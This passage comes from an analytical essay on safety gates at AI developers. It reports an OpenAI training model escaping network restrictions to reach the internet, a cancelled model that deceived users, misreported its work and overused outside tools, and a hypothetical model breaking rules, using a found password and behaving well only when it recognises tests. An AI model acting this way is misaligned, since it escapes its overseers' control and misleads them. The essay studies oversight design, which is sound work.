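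The written framework mostly applied to training at the Critical level, so these stops look like management decisions. The hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run is harder to classify, because the company cited both the breach and the concern about Astra as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI started the run on 28 August, according to its later post on Astra.

On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a chatbot on the internet. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically but didn't, and staff took about another two and a half hours to stop it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

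The limit was clear and the monitor detected that the model had crossed it, but the run wasn't stopped promptly. If the alert was in the highest-priority category, staff also missed the 30-minute deadline that OpenAI had set in August by about two hours. Under OpenAI's later guidelines, a run pauses if nobody acknowledges an alert in time. That rule wouldn't have stopped this run, because somebody acknowledged the alert almost immediately.

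OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. IT之家 reported that training stopped for 11 days. OpenAI decided to resume only after validating its fixes and completing more adversarial tests. With Control Room, it also stopped relying on each research team's own shutdown mechanism.

OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident. It planned a new run with further improvements to alignment, so the stop changed what the company built as well as when. But OpenAI made this decision after the model had reached the internet, and the gate that was supposed to act during the incident had not worked.

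### A release cancelled after bad tests

Later in September, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and worse at asking permission before pushing ahead with tasks, according to extracts that thezvi quotes. It didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done, and at times it tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said that this decision was separate from the September pause, and that the pause didn't affect GPT-6.1 Astra.

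OpenAI later cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Tests clearly influenced the decision, but it is less clear whether the model failed a criterion OpenAI had set in advance. Jain compared the model with its predecessor and, in those extracts, gave no maximum rate of deception. OpenAI may have had a rule that a new model must be no worse than the last one, or its managers may have decided that the results were bad enough to hold the model back. Such a rule would be easy to apply, but it would make GPT-6 Astra the standard whether or not that model was safe enough.

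The decision also has an ordinary commercial explanation. Altman told CNBC that it was part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Few customers want an assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also lost less by cancelling than it might seem, since GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month and the company hoped to train the same base model further for later versions.

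Even so, GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public example of poor alignment test results keeping a nearly finished model off the market. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do with a model that customers would love but that was dangerous in some rare situation.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training a new generation, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. No incident or published threshold explains the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

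The company is using the time to move more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of the dozens it had already moved. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and Amodei said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These efforts are substantial, but readers can't tell from them what result would let training begin.

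The dates suggest that Anthropic did not delay pre-training because it had declared its threshold for automated AI research met. It announced that it had met the threshold on 10 November, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October already mentioned a recent decision to delay pre-training by more than a month. The same signs of faster research may well have worried the company's leaders in October, before they declared the threshold met.

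Tech Trenches is sceptical of the delay because only Anthropic's own documents show the original date, and nobody outside the company will see when training starts. It accepts that Anthropic did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Smaller-scale research continues, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). The delay therefore applies to one very large step, and outsiders can't tell how much it slows the company's overall progress.

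Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but that isn't good evidence of what investors thought about the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

Anthropic may have given up more time earlier in the year. Tech Trenches cites an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. In his November essay, he claimed more broadly that Anthropic had often sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has no real choice.

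### What set off each delay

The table separates what made a company stop from what would allow it to continue. Companies often announce both together, which can make a management decision look like the automatic result of a rule.

| Step held back | Length of delay | What set it off | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Nearly a week of tests | Concern that the model had reached a written threshold | Finding that it had not |
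| Some work on Astra, August 2026 | Varied by workload | Written threshold, soon after an incident | New security requirements |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI models meant for deployment, summer 2026 | Two weeks | Management decision, mainly after an incident | Stronger systems and wider monitoring |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | 11 days | Management decision after an incident | Validated fixes and more adversarial tests |
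| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | Cancelled | Management decision after poor alignment tests | None, though OpenAI may reuse the base model |
| Anthropic's next pre-training run, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | Management decision to raise standards | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

Other delays lasted longer than the two linked to written thresholds. A threshold can still be valuable because it can prompt a pause before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI paused work on Astra because of what the model might be able to do, whereas its September pause began only after a model had escaped its restrictions. Management decisions can address dangers that nobody wrote into a policy, but they depend on who is in charge and how worried those people are at the time.

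### Robinson's criticism

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, including Astra's. He resigned later in 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an Atlantic article explaining his resignation, he wrote that OpenAI isn't taking the care he believes is necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next", The Indian Express reported.

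Robinson thinks that rules and laws matter less than the culture of the people applying them. He criticises OpenAI's reliance on iterative deployment, releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. In passages quoted by thezvi, he argues that AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection and slow, careful planning that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. Yet as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aircraft safety or preventing reactor meltdowns.

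He also wants companies to wait to build systems significantly more capable than today's until new science can establish that a model makes safe choices when nobody is looking. In effect, this would be a very demanding criteria gate before training. On Ezra Klein's programme, Robinson said that researchers don't know how to do it, and that the problem isn't a lack of resources or effort.

OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. In 2026 it both paused training and held back a model, which supports the second claim. The first claim is harder to reconcile with that year's record, because the pauses in July and September followed containment failures, which is close to the pattern Robinson describes. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example for OpenAI, since the company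 found the flaws in internal tests and didn't ship the model.

Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, was more sympathetic than the official statement. He called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and agreed that practices that had worked for models a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Roon defended iterative deployment as a massive success, arguing that if further scaling is now too dangerous, the industry will have learned this by deploying models. Miles Brundage, who regrets helping to spread the idea, accepts that companies have to learn some things from experience. He objects to releasing a product with known flaws when doing so speeds up shipping more than learning.

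Robinson is a single source who left unhappy with the company, and his account doesn't establish that any particular launch should have failed its review. But he helped write the rules and saw them applied a dozen times. If he thinks the reviews were too rushed, his opinion deserves more weight than the same complaint from someone who had only read the published reports.

### Decisions that outsiders don't see

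All 12 of the safety reports that Robinson oversaw were for models that OpenAI launched. A model that a gate stops may never have a system card, so counting published cards can't show how often OpenAI's gates stop anything. Even a complete list of 12 reviews would be too short to show this, because a gate that stops one model in ten would still have a 28% chance of passing 12 in a row.

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about projects they stop, since an announcement might reveal a new capability to competitors or suggest to customers that the next model is in trouble. Researchers may also drop a risky idea before submitting it because they expect it to fail review, in which case the gate has worked but there is no decision on record.

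Reviews that change nothing are just as hard to see. If a safety group approved 100 reports in a row without asking for a change, nobody would announce it. The review would look very much like a formality, but the teams may have done their work well and consulted the group early. To tell the difference, an outsider would need the drafts and the reviewers' comments as well as the final decisions.

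Publicly known delays are probably not typical. Announcing a pause can make a company look responsible, particularly when politicians and competitors are calling for one, while announcing that a review was waived gains it little. Some incidents also become too public to ignore. The known cases show that companies sometimes stop, but not how often, and all of the delays described here come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers that publish less might have stricter gates or none that work.

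An outsider with enough access could examine whether a company's gates have stopped or delayed risky steps. METR had such access at Anthropic in autumn 2026, but it was there to estimate the pace of the company's research, not to count the projects its gates had stopped.

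## Which design choices make a gate effective?

AI companies make few gate decisions and disclose even fewer, so the best measurements of the effects of gates come from hospitals, factories, weapons programmes and ordinary software. Researchers in those fields have compared work done with and without a gate or required plan, and their results are mixed.

### Surgical checklists

In 2008, the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a checklist of 19 items for surgical teams to go through at each operation. Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients treated before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced it. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

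A much larger test came later from Ontario, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before the checklist with about 106,000 after it, at 101 hospitals. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

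The data are compatible with a reduction of up to 20% in the odds of death, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from the checklist. If the fall in deaths was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths over those 106,000 operations. But a near-halving like the one in 2009 is very unlikely. Part of the gap may come from the patients, since about 61% of the Ontario operations were outpatient procedures, where there are few deaths to prevent. Yet emergency patients, of whom about 4.5% died before the checklist was introduced, didn't benefit significantly either.

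Urbach and colleagues suggest that staff in the earlier study may have done better because they knew researchers were watching. Ontario also didn't require formal team training. Apart from the WHO study, the studies that found large effects combined the checklist with extensive training or used a much longer one. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that the 2009 improvement came even though teams didn't complete every item, which led to debate about whether the list or a change in culture caused it.

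Some Ontario teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, those with a fully completed list had less than a quarter of the odds of dying, while those with a partly completed one did no better. Selection probably exaggerates this contrast, because staff may not have time to complete the checklist when a patient is dying.

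People who had helped introduce checklists across Canada objected in Longwoods to the Ontario study's method and conclusions, and feared that publishing it would do patients a disservice. *Safety of surgery*, a 2024 review of meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of others), found that they consistently report fewer complications and deaths with checklists, but rated confidence in them as critically low.

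A compulsory checklist is close to an artifact gate meant mainly to make people prepare better. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance with theirs, but the benefit was modest at most. An AI company that announces it has completed every required risk report is likewise reporting its own compliance. Criteria gates have a related problem if teams score themselves, since it took independent data on deaths and complications to show how little had changed in Ontario. A frontier developer holds far fewer reviews than a province's hospitals, so it could more easily train everyone involved.

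### Plans to release fewer toxic chemicals

Planning requirements seem to have worked better in factories. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) call rules and programmes "management-based" if they make a firm study its risks and plan for them without dictating a technology or a result. Under the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, for example, managers have to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan and train their staff.

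In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals, which required each plant to review its production processes and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that those under the rules cut their toxic releases by more pounds than the others and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which uses differences in when states adopted their programmes, also finds that such programmes can affect releases.

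Bennear's result is the best evidence that a required document with no pass mark can change what people do. However, the states' rules weren't strictly a gate, because a plant could keep operating while it wrote its plan. States that adopted the rules may also have pushed plants to clean up in other ways. And Bennear measured success by what the plants themselves reported, which can depend on whether regulators can check it.

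The plans may have worked partly because toxic chemicals cost money to buy and dispose of, so a manager who has to trace where they go might find savings. An AI company that studies its safeguards is more likely to find new expenses and delays. Required planning should therefore help most where safety also saves money or improves the product, for example when a team finds a flawed training task that teaches the model to cheat.

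A criteria gate would have needed a limit for each plant, and regulators would have struggled to work out what 31,000 different plants could reasonably achieve. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, but regulators know even less about what limits would be right for them, so AI regulators may also have to start by requiring plans.

### Weapons programmes that knew enough

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has long urged the Department of Defense to learn certain things about a weapon before committing more money to it. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) compares 21 programmes that had completed development and started production. The table shows how much their unit costs and schedules grew.

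| Practice | Programmes that followed it | Programmes that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review before starting development | Cost −13.1%, schedule +11.6% | Cost +33.6%, schedule +46.3% |
| At least 90% of design drawings released by the critical design review | Cost −5.5%, schedule +10.3% | Cost +45.1%, schedule +50.3% |
| Prototype of the whole system tested by the critical design review | Schedule +13.3% | Schedule +43.2% |

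These differences are large, but GAO calls the analysis exploratory. It recommends eight practices and looked at two outcomes, which makes up to 16 comparisons, and it accepted results at 90% confidence. If none of the practices mattered, 16 comparisons would still produce 1.6 such results on average. GAO found five, so chance probably doesn't explain them all, although the comparisons overlap and many of the practices had too few programmes for a proper test.

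The list of useful practices also changed from year to year. Based on 17 programmes, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) found a significant benefit from demonstrating critical technologies before development and did not include the prototype test. Defense One (2022) reported a later GAO estimate that an early design review reduced cost growth by 36% and schedule growth by 31%. These reductions are large, but weapons that are easier to develop are also easier to design early, so part of the reduction may be due to the project rather than the review.

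The rule about drawings is an artifact rule. It requires a count of drawings, and nobody has to judge whether the weapon will work. But engineers can't properly draw a part until they have decided how to make it, so the drawings are hard to produce without doing the design. It is much easier to write a risk report without studying the risk. AI developers could ask for artifacts that are similarly hard to fake, such as complete logs of attempts to break out of a sandbox. The prototype test is closer to a criteria gate, though GAO checks only whether a programme tested a prototype, not how well the prototype performed.

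Since 2009, US law has generally required a preliminary design review before a major programme starts development, but officials can waive it. Of 42 programmes that GAO examined in 2020, fewer than half had completed the review before development. Only 11 of the 42 predated the requirement, so at least 11 others apparently started development without the review, either because officials waived it or because the requirement didn't apply to them.

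Documents can also arrive too late to inform a decision, as when a cost estimate is finished after the programme has started. GAO checked whether 13 programmes on a faster track had five parts of a business case, including a technology risk assessment and an independently informed cost estimate. Two programmes had all five at the start and three had none. Most of the missing documents were completed later, and the department made them compulsory only after these programmes had begun.

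GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2022) reported that most major programmes were still passing key decisions without all the recommended knowledge two years later. GAO's Shelby Oakley told Federal News Network that once officials have approved a programme and awarded contracts, its momentum is really difficult to stop. Skipping the preparation doesn't necessarily save time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programmes had entered the rapid track with technology that needed more work, which slowed delivery.

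Weapons programmes are more like frontier training runs than surgery is, because they are few, expensive and hard to reverse. But GAO measured costs and delays to the buyer, which a developer already has reason to avoid, so its figures don't measure how well the same practices would prevent harm to outsiders.

### Outside approval of software changes

The main evidence against adding more approvals is *State of DevOps 2019*, a survey report by DORA, a group that studies how organisations build and release software. Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if an outside board or a senior manager had to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that such approval reduced the share of changes that failed, but found that more approvals led to slower, larger and less frequent releases, which tend to be riskier.

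This was a survey, so poor performance may have led to the approvals rather than resulted from them. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong. Its measure of performance also includes speed, so an approval that takes a week will lower a team's rating even if it is worth the wait.

DORA prefers approval by another member of the same team, combined with automated limits. For example, a program could block any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount. This approach would replace an artifact gate run by distant managers with many small criteria gates run by machines. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* still requires someone other than the author to approve each change, as regulations commonly do.

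Software teams make small changes often and can usually undo them. A frontier developer has more reason to accept a slow review, because it can't undo a theft of its model's weights. However, DORA's point about large releases applies here too. If every review takes three months, the company might train one much more capable model instead of three successive ones, and reviewers would face a bigger jump in capability at each gate.

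AI companies couldn't easily repeat any of these studies on themselves. Suppose a gate halved the share of launches followed by a serious incident, from 10% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, researchers would need over 400 launches with the gate and as many without it. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI. Design choices therefore rest largely on indirect evidence and on reasoning about how gates fail.

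### Fixing the limit and the version

A developer should set the criterion before it sees the results. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed training runs, the informative test passed 30% of the unsafe runs, and 7.7% of the runs that passed were unsafe. Suppose each developer instead did three independent tests of this quality and chose afterwards which one counted. An unsafe run would have about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7^3) of passing at least one test, and the share of passing runs that were unsafe would rise to 14%.

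None of the four comparisons tests this choice directly. The nearest evidence is DORA's finding that respondents with a clear change process, meaning they knew the steps from submission to acceptance, were 1.8 times as likely to be among the best performers. Well-run organisations probably have clearer processes for many reasons, so the process may explain only part of the difference.

The main drawback of setting a limit early is that it may turn out to be wrong. A company could let reviewers tighten a limit at any time but apply any loosening only to the next model. Under this rule, a badly chosen limit would sometimes delay a safe model. The delay would hurt a company that trains only a few large models a year, but the rule removes the temptation to adjust the limit for a model that is about to fail.

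Tying the evidence to one version of the model takes less work. A hash, a short code computed from a file, changes if anyone alters the file, so a program can check whether the weights are the ones the team tested. The version should also include the model's tools, permissions and monitor. DORA warns that failures often come from interactions between components that each seem to work normally, and that a test environment may not reproduce them.

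Strict version control can make a gate impossible to pass, though. If the full tests take ten days and the team updates the model every week, each set of results will be out of date before it is complete. The company could run quick automated tests after each small change and the full tests after any change on a list of big ones, such as a new tool or another round of training. Staff would then have a reason to describe a big change as a small one, so the reviewer should control the list.

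### Refusals, silence and waivers

DORA's results may not apply to an independent reviewer with the power to refuse at an AI company. A board that handles a stream of routine changes can't study each one, while a reviewer at an AI company might have only a few decisions a year and weeks for each. GAO's record is also discouraging, since senior officials had authority over the weapons programmes and most still went ahead without the recommended knowledge. The power to refuse is useful only if the reviewer reads the evidence and is secure enough in the job to annoy people.

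Reviewers can find it hard to keep refusing models, even when each refusal is justified. Let *p* be the chance that a model is unsafe, *H* the harm from passing an unsafe model and *D* the harm from delaying a safe one. A reviewer who wants to minimise the expected harm should refuse when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*. If *H* is 50 times *D*, this means refusing whenever *p* is above about 2%. Among models with a 5% chance of being unsafe, a reviewer who follows this rule will block 19 safe models for every unsafe one. Each refusal may be reasonable, but managers will mostly see safe models delayed for no benefit. A reviewer whose pay or promotion depends on those managers is unlikely to keep refusing for long.

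A gate also needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer gives no answer. Under one proposed US framework, a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If the default is to stop instead, nobody gains by delaying the review or withholding evidence. Oakley's remark about inertia supports stopping by default, because a step is easier to prevent than to reverse after people have committed money to it.

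How long a gate delays work depends on how much reviewing capacity the company pays for. Suppose a model arrives for review every three weeks and each review takes four weeks. After a year, a new model would wait about 16 weeks for its review to start, and managers would press for rushed reviews or exceptions. Faulty instruments like Moreira's monitor add to the delay by blocking good work. Stopping a model can also be dangerous if the company relies on it for tasks like monitoring other models, so the rule should name a fallback, such as the previous version.

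Waivers can undo much of the benefit of a good test. In the example of 1,000 runs, if managers waived half of the informative test's refusals at random, the unsafe share among passed runs would rise from 7.7% to 14.6%, erasing more than half of the test's improvement. Managers may choose better than at random, but they may also choose whichever project is most urgent.

A company can limit waivers by giving each one an expiry date, a named signatory and extra safeguards, though it will then sometimes have to hold back work that everyone involved believes is safe. Publishing waivers lets outsiders see whether exceptions have become routine, but it may also reveal commercial plans or weaknesses that an attacker could use. Delaying publication would reduce these problems.

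Publishing a number also gives people a reason to make it look good. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect compliance once the province published their figures. An AI company could similarly reduce its waivers to zero by loosening its limits, so it should publish changes to its limits together with its waivers.

### Testing the gate with bad submissions

A company can test its gate by submitting something that should fail. For an artifact gate, this might be a risk report that leaves out one of the model's tools or relies on tests of an older version. For a criteria gate, it might be a model whose safeguards engineers have weakened on purpose. The company should also include some sound submissions, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted flaw.

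The evidence for this choice comes from related practices. DORA calls a disaster recovery plan useless if nobody tests it, yet only 40% of its respondents tested recovery at least once a year on their production systems. Organisations that acted on what they learned from such exercises were 1.4 times as likely to be among the best performers. Moreira's mutation tests applied the same idea to software.

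Planted submissions partly solve the problem of rare decisions. A company with three launches a year can't learn much from its reviewers' record on real models, but it can plant as many flawed submissions as it has time to review. If it plants ten flaws and the reviewers catch them all, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 74% of flaws of that kind. If it plants only three and they catch all three, the figure is 37%.

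Reviewing deliberately flawed safety cases takes a lot of time. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, so reviewing ten flawed cases at that depth would take one person more than three years. A company could shorten the work by planting a flaw in one section and having only that section reviewed. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, and someone has to make sure that a model that wrongly passes is never used. Even so, a company that makes only a few real decisions a year would probably learn more from a few planted cases than from adding another signature.

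### An internal deployment gate written three ways

Suppose a developer wants to give 2,000 employees a new model that can run code and change files in the company's repositories. The main worry is that the model will get around a restriction to finish a task. The developer has a test of 500 tasks, each of which the model could finish with less work by breaking a rule. All the figures here are invented.

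Written as an artifact gate, the specification might be: "Before employees outside the research team use the model, the team must file a report. The report must describe the model's access, give the results of the restriction test and discuss every case in which the model broke a rule. The head of research must sign it."

A criteria gate might require the research team to show that the model breaks a rule in fewer than 1% of 500 test tasks before employees outside the team use it.

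Suppose the model clearly breaks a rule in three tasks. In three others, it uses a password it found in a colleague's file, and the two human graders disagree about whether the rules allowed this.

The artifact gate lets the model through as soon as the team files its report. The team might describe all six cases honestly, and a careful employee who read the report might avoid giving the model certain tasks. But the gate would also have let the model through if there had been 60 cases.

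The model passes the criteria gate with a rate of 0.6% if only the clear cases count, but fails with a rate of 1.2% if the disputed cases count too. The specification doesn't define which cases count, and a team in a hurry will find good reasons to exclude the disputed ones. A rule that every disputed case counts would remove the choice, but it would block the model without letting anyone find out whether the result was bad luck.

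A combined gate could have these rules:

1. The approval covers one set of weights, tools, permissions and monitoring software. Any change closes the gate again unless it is on a list of minor changes that the reviewer has approved.
2. The team fixes the tasks and the grading instructions before the test. If the two graders disagree, the case counts as a broken rule.
3. With zero or one broken rule in 500 tasks, the model meets the criterion. With ten or more, it fails. With two to nine, the team must run 1,500 new tasks, and the model meets the criterion only if it breaks a rule in at most eight of them.
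4. The team writes a report explaining why the tasks resemble the planned work and what they leave out. A reviewer who doesn't answer to the research team can refuse the model for written reasons, but can't approve one that has failed the test.
5. Employees keep using the previous model until the reviewer approves the new one. If the reviewer takes more than five working days after the test, the chief executive must find more reviewers, but the gate stays closed.
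6. The chief executive can grant a waiver for at most 14 days and 50 named employees, and must tell the board immediately. The company publishes each waiver within 90 days.
7. Twice a year, an outside assessor submits a flawed case without warning the reviewer.

Under these rules, the model gets the longer test whether it broke three rules or six, so the dispute over the password can't change the outcome. If the first test took four days, the longer one would take about 12 at the same pace, and employees would do without the new model in the meantime.

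The table shows how likely a model is to meet the numerical criterion under each rule, assuming that the tasks are independent.

| True rate of rule-breaking | Criteria gate | Combined gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.6% | 82% | 56% |
| 1% | 44% | 7% |
| 2% | 3% | Less than 0.1% |

The simple criteria gate lets through 44% of models that are exactly at the limit. The combined gate reduces this to 7%, but it also blocks 44% of models with a true rate of 0.6%, a rate the developer considers acceptable. A bigger test would separate the two groups better but take longer.

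The developer should also check that the limit makes sense for the planned use. If 2,000 employees each gave the model ten tasks a day, and one task in 100 offered a similar temptation, a rate of 0.6% would mean about 1.2 violations a day. This may be acceptable if the monitor catches them and the damage is easy to repair. If a violation could delete the company's backups, the rate would be too high, and removing the model's access to the backups would probably help more than a stricter limit.

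More tasks don't help if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. Suppose the model breaks only five rules in the longer test and so meets the criterion, but the reviewer sees in the transcripts that it often remarks that a task looks artificial. Under the criteria gate, this observation couldn't affect the decision. Under the combined rules, the reviewer can refuse and explain why, and the team could then build new tasks from employees' past work and see whether the rate of broken rules stays the same.
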